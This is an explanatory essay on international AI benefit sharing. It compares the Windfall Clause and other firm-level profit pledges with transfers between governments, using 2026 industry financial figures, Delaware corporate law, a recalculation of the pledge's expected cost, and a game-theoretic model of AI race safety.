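# Sharing the gains from advanced AI: commitments by firms or transfers between governments

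## The problem and the two routes

International AI benefit sharing means spreading the economic gains from artificial intelligence (AI) to people in countries that might otherwise see little of them. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis for the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes three things that companies or states could share: the resources for building AI, such as chips and training; access to finished systems; and money. Money lets the recipient choose what to buy, but it gives a country no say in how the technology develops.

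Proposals for sharing the money follow two main routes. Companies can commit in advance to give away part of their profits, or governments can tax the companies and pass part of the revenue to other countries. Interest in both grew out of the possibility of windfall profits, annual profits large enough to be measured against the world economy. The Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal that AI firms promise to donate a rising share of any such profits, has an indicative threshold of 1% of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. GWP will pass $128 trillion in 2026, according to the International Monetary Fund's October forecast, as reported in Minfin's *Світова економіка перевищить $128 трлн* (2026). One per cent of that is about $1.28 trillion, more than any company has ever earned in a year.

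### Why the gains might stay where they arise

A company's profit belongs to its shareholders. Seven people and two companies own more than a third of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Its chief executive and six other co-founders own about 10% between them, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Amazon owns nearly 15% and Google around 13%, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

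Some of that money does reach other countries. Amazon and Google have shareholders of their own in many countries, and anyone with savings can now buy Anthropic stock. Norway's public wealth fund (a state-owned fund that holds shares or other assets for the benefit of citizens) invests in thousands of companies around the world. But this money goes to people and states that already have capital, in proportion to how much they have.

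The firms are also concentrated in very few places. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic are both American, and together they take most of the revenue from frontier models, the most capable ones available. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined revenue at a rate of $105 billion a year in August 2026, and cites an estimate of around $175 billion for the whole generative AI industry in June. Every other specialist model developer was below $1 billion a year at the last count. The two leaders' revenues are hard to compare exactly because, when a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share.

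China is a distant second. Its six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. It also found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The only other place that matters as much is Taiwan, where TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

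A host state is the country that can tax and regulate a leading AI firm because the firm is based there. For nearly all the leading developers, that country is the United States or China. Other countries can tax AI companies' local sales to some extent, but the largest sums would go first to Washington or Beijing, into budgets that legislators and officials draw up for their own populations.

### Who makes money from AI in 2026

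The specialist labs have plenty of revenue but hardly any profit. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Its net loss was $23.29 billion, but accounting changes in the value of convertible notes explain most of the year's net losses. OpenAI did much worse on operating profit, the measure that matters here. It lost $10.9 billion from operations on revenue of $10 billion, as Jin reported in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, using documents the company gave investors.

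The labs pay much of their revenue to suppliers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same quarter, or close to 60 cents for every dollar of revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The labs mostly rent their computers from cloud companies, which are using up their own cash to invest. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft put over $210 billion into capital investment in that quarter, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

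The chipmaker Nvidia is making the profit. In the quarter that ended on 25 October it sold $115.8 billion of products, $60.1 billion of that to the biggest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Its net profit was $65.3 billion, and it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, according to Business Today's *Nvidia Q3 earnings*. But Nvidia invests in AI companies that then buy its chips, and the British magazine Prospect argues that this makes it hard to tell a boom from money moving between balance sheets. At the least, Nvidia's profit depends on other firms continuing to build data centres at a loss or close to it.

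Even so, Nvidia falls well short of a windfall in the sense above. Four quarters like the last one would bring it about $261 billion, roughly 0.2% of GWP, or a fifth of the threshold. Anthropic is much further away. Mint reported that its revenue had reached a rate of $81 billion a year by the end of October. Even if the company had no costs, its profit would be only about a sixteenth of the threshold. Goldman Sachs analysts do not expect it to have a full year of positive free cash flow until 2030.

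So windfall profits are hypothetical for the labs, and a promise to share them costs the labs nothing this year. But those profits may not be remote. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. You and Bye calculate that if it kept tripling every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years. They use this calculation to argue that either growth will slow before then or AI will reshape the economy, not to forecast that the tripling will continue. Investors valued Anthropic at nearly $1.8 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so they evidently expected large profits at some stage.

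The figures also matter for deciding who should make commitments. Most of the profit from AI has so far gone to chipmakers and cloud companies. If that continues, a commitment signed only by the labs won't cover most of the profit, however generous its terms.

### The case that markets will do the work

The gains from advanced AI may spread without commitments by firms or transfers between governments. Clare and colleagues list this possibility first among the challenges to benefit sharing. They note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded openly available models hundreds of millions of times, that prices for advanced models are falling fast, and that companies have a reason to widen access because they want new customers. Chinese developers have since strengthened the argument. Fortune (2026) reported that their models compete with American ones on capability and cost far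 less, and at one point in mid-July the five most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among many providers, were all Chinese.

Chinese firms have much of the usage on that marketplace but, overall, about a tenth of the two American leaders' revenue. This is roughly what one would expect where competition passes the gain to users through low prices. If competition did this everywhere, there would be no windfall to share. Low prices and windfall profits largely exclude each other, so a promise that takes effect only above a very high level of profit works as insurance against the case in which competition fails.

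Low prices still leave some people out. A model is of little use to a business without reliable electricity or staff who can work with it, and Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, name poor infrastructure and gaps in education among the obstacles outside rich countries. They also raise the possibility that very capable AI could raise output while lowering wages. Cheap access to AI would only partly compensate someone whose wage had fallen. The market argument is a good answer to the claim that poor countries will get nothing from AI, but a weaker one to the claim that they will get much less, and later.

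### Sharing at home and sharing abroad

Writers on this subject often confuse how a country divides the gains from AI among its own people with how much of the gains goes to other countries. Wiaterek and Snoeij separate the two questions and expect more progress on the first, because the incentives are stronger at home. American politicians, for example, have more reason to help people who lose their jobs in Ohio than in Manila, because the people in Ohio vote in American elections.

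The American proposals of 2026 fit that expectation. According to Prospect, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% levy on AI companies, payable in shares to the US government; President Trump talked of companies "giving back something to the public"; and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested giving 5% of his company to an American public wealth fund. In each case the intended beneficiaries are Americans, about 4% of the world's people. The usual models for such funds also benefit people at home. Norway's supports Norwegian public services, and Alaska's pays the state's residents a yearly sum.

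Altman's idea also shows that the choice of route does not determine who benefits. The offer came from a company, but the money would stay in one country. A government can tax at home and spend abroad, as it does with foreign aid. The question of how to share money within a country then arises again in the receiving country, because a payment to a poor country's treasury may not reach its poorer citizens.

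### The two routes in four steps

A firm-level commitment is any promise by a company to give part of its profits or shares to the public, whether or not a court could enforce it. An intergovernmental transfer is money that one government pays to another, directly or through an international fund. Both require the same four design decisions.

| Step | Firm-level commitment | Intergovernmental transfer |
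|---|---|---|
| Who promises | A company, by contract, public pledge or founding document | Governments, by treaty or in their budgets |
| What triggers payment | Usually the company's own profit passing a set level | A tax falling due, a formula in a treaty, or a yearly budget vote |
| Who collects | A distributor, the body that receives the company's payments and passes them on | A national tax authority, and sometimes an international fund after it |
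| Who receives | Whomever the promise names, in any country | Other governments, which then decide how to spend it |

An American company might earn $1.5 trillion in a year, and a network of clinics in Malawi could use some of the money. Under a firm-level commitment, once the company's profit passes the agreed level, the company pays the distributor, and the distributor pays the clinics. No legislator has to approve the payments. This route depends on the company paying, but the company made the promise voluntarily and may try to avoid paying once it owes $100 billion instead of nothing.

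Under an intergovernmental transfer, collecting the money is almost routine, because the US Treasury taxes the company, which cannot simply decline to pay. The difficulty comes later, when Congress has to send some of the money abroad despite all the competing uses for it at home, and the Malawian government has to pass it on to the clinics.

Both routes can operate at once, since a company that donates part of its profit still owes tax on the rest. A single scheme can also combine them. For example, Clare and colleagues mention a proposal for an "AI Growth Bond", which would acquire shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends internationally.

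### Free-riding

Both routes face a difficulty that isn't specific to AI. Suppose ten households share a private lane full of potholes. Resurfacing it costs $10,000, and a smooth lane is worth $3,000 to each household, so the job is worth doing. But no household would gain by paying the full cost alone, and each does best if the other nine pay and it uses the new surface for free. This is called free-riding, and if enough households try it, the lane doesn't get resurfaced. Economists use the term "collective action problem" for the difficulty of getting several parties to pay for something they all want, and they have formal models of when an agreement to pay will hold.

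Rich governments may be in the same position as the households. Suppose they all want poorer countries to remain stable through a period of rapid automation. Help from any one government contributes to that stability, and the others benefit whether or not they contributed, so each is tempted to give less and hope the others give more. AI companies face a similar temptation. If one gives away a tenth of its profit and the public becomes friendlier to the whole industry as a result, its rivals benefit too, and they can still spend that share of their own profit on chips.

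People easily mistake unwillingness for free-riding, in which a government wants the transfers made but waits for others to pay. A government whose voters care little about people abroad does not want the transfers at all, so dividing the bill fairly will not change its mind.

A giver may also act without any agreement with the others, if it gains something they cannot share. Clare and colleagues point out that a leading state may offer AI to other countries to win partners and keep market share from a rival. The United States or China could start doing this now, without a treaty. But they would favor countries where they want influence, so a poor country with little to offer either side could expect little.

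## The Windfall Clause of 2020

A company can promise to share its profits without waiting for a treaty or for its rivals to do the same. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out how to write that promise into a contract. The Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, published the report. OpenAI was one of several funders and employed the lead author, Cullen O'Keefe, by the time the report came out.

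The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI firm could keep its profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and share anything above it with everyone. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Bostrom on the common good and add a formula and a legal case. They offer the clause as a basis for discussion and say they are "not very confident" that firms ought to adopt it.

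*The Windfall Clause: Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good* addresses a future it describes as unlikely but possible, in which AI does most of the work that people now do for pay, a handful of firms own the AI, and their shareholders receive most of the gains. Retraining would not help people who lost their jobs, because AI would be better at the new jobs too. Poor countries might also lose the chance to grow through factories and cheap labor. If AI instead made many firms moderately rich, the Clause would have almost no effect, and the paper favors other policies for that case.

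Profit here means a company's income before income tax. The firm that makes the promise, called the signatory, signs a contract with the distributor, which gains a legal claim to the money. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, defined a windfall as profit that no firm could earn without a transformative breakthrough in AI. But the formula counts all of a signatory's profit, so nobody has to decide which dollars came from AI.

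### Six requirements for the formula

The formula, or windfall function, sets how much a signatory owes at each level of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues want it to have six properties:

- Transparency: outsiders can easily work out what a firm owes and whether it has paid.
- Scale-sensitivity: the bill depends on the size of the world economy, since a profit that looks enormous today might be ordinary in a much richer world.
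- Adequacy: the payments are large enough to make a real difference to the problems behind the proposal.
- Pre-windfall commitment: firms start paying small amounts before their profits reach the windfall level.
- Incentive alignment: a firm is always better off earning more, so it has no reason to hold its profits down.
- Competitiveness: a signatory can still keep up with rivals that have not signed.

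The small early payments would let the distributor practise while few people have a reason to fight over the money. They would also make it harder for a firm to argue later that it never meant to be bound, because it would have been paying for years. But they may put firms off, since a company willing to sign away part of a hypothetical trillion dollars might hesitate over a promise that costs money soon.

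Adequacy and competitiveness conflict because a firm cannot spend the same dollar on a donation and on chips. *The Windfall Clause* proposes keeping the rates low until a firm is far enough ahead to afford higher ones.

### The brackets

Their example of a windfall function works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each successive band of profit.

| Annual profit as a share of GWP | Rate on the profit in this band | The band in dollars, with GWP at $128 trillion |
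|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $128 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $128 billion to $1.28 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.28 trillion to $12.8 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $12.8 trillion |

A signatory with a profit of 2% of GWP would owe nothing on profit up to 0.1% of GWP, 1% of profit between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, and 20% of profit above 1% of GWP. That totals 0.209% of GWP, or about a tenth of its profit.

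O'Keefe and colleagues also give the example of a hypothetical firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the OECD forecasts that gross world product will be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the last $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, which is more than Americans gave to charity in 2018.

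A firm would owe more on the same profit if the world economy were smaller. With GWP at $128 trillion, roughly its level in 2026, a firm that earned $5 trillion would owe about $756 billion. If AI makes the whole world richer, the thresholds rise, and a firm has to earn more before it owes anything.

The 1% rate is roughly the share of pre-tax profit that a typical large American company already gives to charity. The 20% rate is just below the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%. *The Windfall Clause* argues that a firm is unlikely ever to reach the 50% band, because even with a generous profit margin of 20% it would need sales equal to half of GWP.

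Since each rate applies only to profits within its band, a firm that crosses a threshold doesn't suddenly owe a large sum, and it always keeps at least half of each extra dollar before tax. But at 1% of GWP, the amount owed on each extra dollar rises from 1 cent to 20 cents, so a firm just above that line has a much stronger reason to understate its profits than a firm just below it does.

The brackets also apply to each firm separately, so the total owed depends on how profit is divided among firms. Suppose AI companies together earn profits equal to 5% of GWP, which in 2026 would be $6.4 trillion. If one company earns all of it, it owes about $1.04 trillion. If ten companies earn equal shares, each owes about $5 billion, and the distributor gets $51 billion, a twentieth as much. Shareholders as a group would be just as rich in either case. The AI industry of 2026, with its separate chipmakers,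 cloud companies and labs, looks more like the ten-company case.

### What firms would owe now

Almost no company would have owed anything when the report came out. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06% of gross world product by the report's estimate, so it would have paid nothing. That estimate uses a figure of $59.5 billion, which appears to be Apple's profit after tax. Adding back tax at 21% gives about $75 billion, still below that year's threshold of $86 billion. The exception was Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, which earned about $111 billion and would have owed 1% of the amount above the threshold, or roughly $250 million.

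Nvidia would now owe money under the Clause. Four quarters like its latest would bring it a net profit of $261 billion, about twice the $128 billion at which payments begin. One per cent of the excess is $1.3 billion, but Nvidia would owe more than that because the Clause applies to profit before tax. If its tax rate were 21%, its pre-tax profit would be about $331 billion and it would owe about $2 billion, less than a tenth of what it returned to shareholders in its latest quarter.

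Any other signatory would owe 1% of its pre-tax profit above $128 billion, so a company that earned $150 billion would pay $220 million. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing, because both had operating losses in the latest figures.

The clearest case is a chipmaker, which is awkward because O'Keefe and colleagues wrote the proposal for firms that build or use AI systems capable of generating a windfall. It isn't obvious that this covers a company that makes its money selling the chips. A real contract would have to specify whether such a company is included.

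A windfall clause would also have to define profit. Pre-tax profit usually includes changes in the value of a company's investments, and Google's stake in Anthropic was worth about $230 billion at the end of Anthropic's first day of trading. A 20% rise in Anthropic's share price could therefore add about $46 billion to Google's reported profit, even if Google's own business had barely changed. This hardly matters at a contribution rate of 1%, but at 20% it would lead to legal disputes. *The Windfall Clause* leaves accounting methods for later discussion, in particular how to let firms reinvest without a penalty.

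The size of the world economy is easier to agree on. The contract could use the figure published by one body, such as the World Bank. But it would also have to specify the measure, since economists also calculate gross world product with an adjustment for lower prices in poorer countries, which gives a much larger total and so a higher threshold.

### Why signing would be lawful

More large American companies incorporate in Delaware than in any other state, so O'Keefe and colleagues focus on its law. A Delaware company can give to charity, but its directors must act in the company's interests. A shareholder could complain that directors who promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars are breaching that duty.

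Judges would normally apply the business judgment rule, under which they defer to directors who had no personal stake in a decision, informed themselves properly and rationally believed the decision would help the company. The benefit can be as vague as goodwill. Delaware courts also require the size of a gift to be reasonable, and they have looked to federal tax law for guidance, which lets a company deduct donations of up to 10% of its taxable income.

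Courts haven't treated that figure as a strict limit. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, a Delaware court approved a settlement that included company donations to a museum for the chief executive's art collection. The parties' estimates of the gift ranged from 7% to 17% of the company's net income, and the court never decided which was right. *The Windfall Clause* found only a handful of modern challenges to company gifts, and in none of them had an American court struck down the gift.

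Under the brackets above, a signatory's payments would exceed the guideline once its profit passed about 1.9% of GWP. The $5 trillion firm would pay 9.8% of its profit, just within the guideline. *The Windfall Clause* replies that a court should judge the promise by what the directors could know when they signed. The cost at that point is the size of the future bill multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, discounted further because the payments are a long way off.

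"The Windfall Clause" compares a promise to share a windfall with stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options at 6 cents a share. Investors had valued the whole company at about $100 million earlier that year. Zuckerberg used the options in 2012 and 2013 and gained more than $5.3 billion before tax. In hindsight, a small start-up had paid its chief executive over fifty times its own value. But 6 cents was the market value of a share when Facebook issued the options, so by any estimate its directors could have made then, they cost the company very little. Similarly, a promise to share a windfall can cost a firm little when it signs, even if the firm later owes an enormous sum.

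The comparison is better evidence for the claim about timing than for the claim that the company benefits. Options gave Zuckerberg a reason to raise the share price, which the other shareholders also wanted, whereas a promise to donate gives nobody at the company a reason to earn more. So the legal case also needs the benefits that *The Windfall Clause* describes elsewhere, such as easier hiring and a lower risk that a government will seize the firm or tax it heavily. *The Windfall Clause* cites research in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. That correlation is little evidence of what an AI lab would save by signing. Still, the business judgment rule isn't a demanding test, since it requires only a rational belief in some benefit.

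Time limits on lawsuits also help the signatory. By analogy with Delaware's limits for similar claims, shareholders would have about three years from the signing to sue. A shareholder who waited until the profits arrived would probably be too late, because payments under an old contract do not count as new wrongs.

*The Windfall Clause* covers China, the other main host state, more briefly. It describes the legal position there as a promising start, because Chinese company law requires firms to bear social responsibilities and tax law rewards donations. But none of its authors is an expert in Chinese law.

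### Checking the expected cost

The argument depends on the expected cost being low, and O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that cost from their $5 trillion example. They suppose that in 2019 a firm has a 1% chance of reaching that profit by 2060, and that if it does, it owes $488.12 billion every year from then on. They convert those payments to their 2019 value by discounting them 10% a year, roughly what it costs an internet software company to raise money. The payments would be worth $64.9 billion if they were certain, so a 1% chance of owing them has an expected cost of $649 million.

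Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $414 million that year, also in 2010 dollars. The promise would cost about 1.6 times as much.

There is a slip in this calculation. The authors multiply by 0.9 for every year of delay, but the ordinary way to discount at 10% is to divide by 1.1. Someone who invests $1 at 10% has $1.10 a year later, so $1.10 next year is worth $1 now. The two sums, in billions of dollars, are:

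- Multiplying by 0.9: 488.12 × (0.9⁴¹ + 0.9⁴² + …) = 64.9
- Dividing by 1.1: 488.12 × (1/1.1⁴¹ + 1/1.1⁴² + …) = 107.9

Multiplying by 0.9 amounts to a discount rate of about 11.1%. The difference from the ordinary method is trivial over one year but adds up over 41. The ordinary method gives an expected cost of about $1.08 billion, or 2.6 times Gilead's donations.

The argument still holds after the correction, because $1.08 billion is little for a firm with even a small chance of earning $5 trillion a year. The assumed date and probability affect the expected cost far more than the correction does. If the payments began after 10 years instead of 41, the expected cost would be about 19 times higher, or nearly $21 billion. Raising the chance from 1% to 10% would multiply the expected cost by ten.

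Directors who signed in 2026 would find it hard to defend assuming a 41-year delay. "The Windfall Clause" took its date from a survey of AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would outperform people at all economically relevant tasks by 2061. At a 10% discount rate, a dollar due in 41 years is worth about 2 cents today, so Anthropic's stock market value makes sense only if the profits come well before then. A cost of $21 billion would be a little over 1% of that value, and a court might well accept it. But the directors would need to show benefits on a similar scale, and they could no longer treat the promise as almost free.

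The legal argument is strongest for the firms that are least likely to have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues recognize this problem and call the project time-sensitive, because a firm that expects windfall profits has much more to lose by signing.

### Shares, bonds and caps

*The Windfall Clause* sketches several other ways to calculate what a firm owes. It considers market value an especially promising basis, since managers can't easily push it down without angering shareholders. But a firm might then owe money in a year without any profit. Anthropic, for example, has a huge valuation and an operating loss. The paper also suggests smaller obligations for firms that are more likely to earn a windfall, since the same promise costs them more, but this would give the easiest terms to the firms whose promises matter most.

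A firm could also promise shares instead of cash. Once its profit or market value passed a set level, it would issue new shares and give them to a nonprofit. If a company with 80 shares issued 20 more, the nonprofit would own a fifth of the company and receive a fifth of any future dividends. A contingent convertible bond would have the same effect. The nonprofit would hold the bond from the start but could convert it into shares only if the firm earned windfall profits.

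*The Windfall Clause* proposes making these shares non-voting, partly because Delaware courts look harder at deals that hand over control of a company. The public would then get income from the AI but no say in how the firm used it.

Promising the nonprofit shares might also help a signatory attract investors, who could otherwise avoid a firm that would owe a fifth of its windfall to charity and put their money into a rival that had promised nothing. The signatory could sell new investors preferred stock, which has a claim on the profits ahead of the nonprofit's. However, the more it promised them, the less the nonprofit would get.

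Another option is a cap on profit. Each share could pay its owner dividends up to a fixed total, and everything beyond that would go to the distributor. OpenAI had such a cap for its first outside investors when the report came out. A cap more directly limits the extreme wealth a few people would gain, but it eventually leaves shareholders with stock that can never pay them again.

None of these versions accounts for tax. An American signatory in the 20% band that had used up its deduction for donations would lose about 41 cents of each extra dollar to tax and the Clause together, or 71 cents in the 50% band. *The Windfall Clause* accepts that the formula may need an adjustment for this but doesn't propose one.

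Under every version that depends on a windfall, the public also gets little until a few firms are already extremely rich. Huang (2024), in *Predistribution over Redistribution*, objects to that order of events. Huang accepts that redistribution might be essential, but would focus on giving many people the opportunity to benefit from AI from the start, so that less inequality arises. A government could do this whether or not any firm had signed the Clause, so the objection is stronger against relying on the Clause than against having one.

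### Who would hand out the money

O'Keefe and colleagues want a distributor that does as much good as possible with each dollar and resists improper influence. They also want the public to see it as legitimate and firms to be willing to deal with it. They sketch three possibilities.

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would be a panel of experts in fields such as public health and economics that makes grants to projects backed by good evidence. The case for it is that money does much more good in some places than in others. *The Windfall Clause* cites an estimate that a year of healthy life can cost as little as $100 in a poor country, while American health programs will often pay $50,000 or more for one.

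But these experts would be unelected and would control a great deal of money. *The Windfall Clause* therefore suggests recruiting them from different countries, barring them from approving grants that mainly help their own, and limiting what any one country can receive. It also suggests giving an outside party the right to sue managers who misuse the fund. In the United States, usually only a state's attorney general can sue, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so.

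The Windfall Trust would treat all living people, or perhaps all adults, as equal beneficiaries. It could pay the money out or invest it for later, and beneficiaries could hold the trustees to account in court. Equal shares are easy to explain and to defend as fair, but they are small. If a firm earned 2% of GWP in 2026, it would owe about $268 billion, or roughly $33 for each of the world's 8 billion people. If the money went only to the poorest tenth, they would get about $330 each.

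The AI for Good Fund would pay teams, or "pods", to use AI for the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which are shared targets for problems such as poverty and poor health. One pod might work on health and another on infrastructure. Governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives could share seats on the oversight body that funds the pods. This would probably appeal to firms most, since they would help run the fund and could show off what AI can do. It would also give donors some influence over how their donations are spent, which might be on their own products. To limit this influence, "The Windfall Clause" proposes letting a firm donate AI services instead of cash only when a pod asks for them.

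### What the Windfall Trust does today

Windfall Trust began as a project of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI. The institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes research on a global fund in which everyone on Earth would own a share. The fund would pay the most vulnerable people first and work towards an income floor for everybody. That is a sensible change from equal payments, which would give each person very little. In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit. Windfall Trust is now an organisation, but the fund is no longer its main work.

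That nonprofit still aims to share the gains from AI widely, but it now mostly helps governments prepare for AI's economic effects. Its founder and chief executive, Adrian Brown, once advised the UK Cabinet Office. It calls itself a "policy accelerator", according to London Futurists' *Windfall Trust and the Economic Singularity*, and has run a scenarios exercise for the UK. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a collection of policies for responding to AI, from help with sudden job losses to changes for an economy that needs much less human labor.

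In August 2026 OpenAI announced a grant for Windfall Trust to expand a network of working groups in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, the European Union and Latin America (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). The groups will study taxes, welfare and jobs under different assumptions about AI, and a new international group will work on coordination between countries. The project is one of 14 that will share only $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credit for using OpenAI's models. The projects run for six months and will report their results in 2027.

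## Would firms sign the clause and keep to it?

Signing a Windfall Clause costs a firm little at first but could later cost it hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The firm needs a good reason to sign, and the distributor needs a way to collect from a company that has become extremely rich and would rather keep the money.

O'Keefe and colleagues hope that firms will sign to win goodwill and to lower the risk of seizure or heavy taxes. Firms would gain the goodwill immediately and might never have to pay. But a private contract can't stop a government from taxing a signatory, which could end up paying twice unless the clause accounts for such taxes. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest that a well-designed global tax could replace the payments, with an independent body deciding whether a given tax qualifies.

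They also point out that a firm's willingness to sign is some evidence that it doesn't expect a windfall soon. So the list of signatories could easily leave out the firms most likely to earn one.

### Racing for the prize

AI companies may have a stronger reason to sign if they are in a dangerous race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the Clause to a mathematical model of such a race that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016.

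In the model, each firm has a capability, which is how fast it could build transformative AI if it took no precautions. Capabilities are random numbers between zero and a maximum, μ. Each firm chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster, which would leave every firm with nothing. For example, a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

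Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a firm, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the firm gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", a measure of how much the firm minds a rival's victory. At an enmity of 0 the firm is as happy for the rival to win as to win itself, and at 1 it finds the rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that enmity is 0.5 and the leader's capability is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up's. If the leader chose full safety, the runner-up could win by setting its own safety just below 0.8. It would do so, because winning would be worth almost 0.8 to it and losing only 0.5. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.4. The runner-up would then have to go down to 0.2 to win, which would be worth 0.2 to it, the same as losing (half of 0.4). The leader therefore wins, with a 60% chance of causing a disaster, although both firms would have been better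 off if both had chosen full safety. In general, the winner's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

### What the pledge changes

Now suppose all the firms sign a Windfall Clause, and the winner must give a share τ of the prize to good causes. "Donation enmity", d, measures how much a firm minds the money going there. At 0 the firm values the donations as much as keeping the money, and at 1 it considers them as bad as a disaster. If s is the winner's safety, the expected payoffs are:

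| | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| No clause | s | (1 − e) × s |
| With a clause | [(1 − τ) + τ(1 − d)] × s | [(1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)] × s |

The term for donations, τ(1 − d), is the same for the winner and the loser, so it matters less who wins as the pledge grows. With a pledge of half the prize and a donation enmity of 0.3, winning safely is worth 0.85 and losing safely is worth 0.6, so the gap is half as large as it would be without the pledge. In effect, enmity falls from e to e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), or from 0.5 to about 0.29. The leader with a lead of 0.2 can now choose a safety of 0.68 instead of 0.4. If the firms pledge the whole prize, nobody gains by winning and everyone can choose full safety.

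Bova and colleagues' standard case is a race between two firms with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2. Without a clause, the chance of a disaster is 23%, averaged over all possible leads. Each firm is equally likely to win or lose, so its expected payoff is 0.771 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5), or 0.578. If both firms pledge the whole prize and the donation enmity is 0.3, the chance of disaster falls to zero and each firm's payoff rises to 1 − 0.3, or 0.7.

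Pledging half the prize lowers the chance of disaster in the race from 23% to 14%, with a payoff of about 0.62. The brackets that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 would take about 15% of a $5 trillion profit at the 2026 level of gross world product, and a 15% pledge lowers the chance of disaster only to 21%. The safety argument therefore supports a much larger pledge than the one they drafted.

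### When firms gain from joining

Bova and colleagues find that firms gain from joining in a wide range of cases, and that joining is more attractive when the race is more dangerous. In the standard race, firms gain from pledging everything as long as donation enmity is below about 0.42. The table applies Bova and colleagues' equations to the standard race and to three more dangerous ones.

| Race | Chance of disaster without a clause | Firm's payoff without a clause | Highest donation enmity at which firms gain by pledging everything |
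|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, enmity 0.5, maximum capability 2 | 23% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| The same with five firms | 45% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| The same with enmity of 1 | 42% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| The same with maximum capability of 1 | 42% | 0.44 | 0.56 |

A race with more firms is more dangerous because the two front-runners are likely to be closer together. A lower maximum capability has the same effect. As the payoff from racing falls, firms will accept a clause they like less. With five firms in the race, each would sign even if it would rather a rival kept the prize than have it go to the chosen causes. Bova and colleagues sensibly add that nobody should make a race more dangerous to get signatures.

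Their third finding is that firms rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. This matters because a firm is most likely to regret its promise when it can see that it is winning. The evidence is that firms that know each other's capabilities can usually still agree on some clause. For example, with a lead of 0.2 and a donation enmity of 0.3, a pledge of 68% is enough for full safety and raises the leader's payoff from 0.4 to about 0.8.

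But a firm thinking of withdrawing has to compare the clause it signed with no clause. Bova and colleagues expect the leader to want a weaker clause but still prefer the original to none. Under their own equations, though, the leader often does better with none. In the standard race, a leader that is more than 0.5 ahead can be fully safe without a clause, so the clause only costs it money. This happens 56% of the time. If the firms had pledged everything at a donation enmity of 0.3, the leader would do better without the clause whenever its lead was above 0.35, which happens 68% of the time, or 38% with five firms. The losers, who don't have to pay, would always want to keep the clause.

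### The assumptions behind the model

The results depend most on donation enmity. To gain from pledging everything in the standard race, a firm has to value a dollar given away at 58 cents or more. A company that cared only about its own profit would have a donation enmity of 1. The Clause would then shrink the payoffs of winning and losing in the same proportion, and firms would race exactly as before. So the argument works for labs whose leaders care a good deal about what the donations would achieve, but not for the profit-maximizing firms that economists usually assume.

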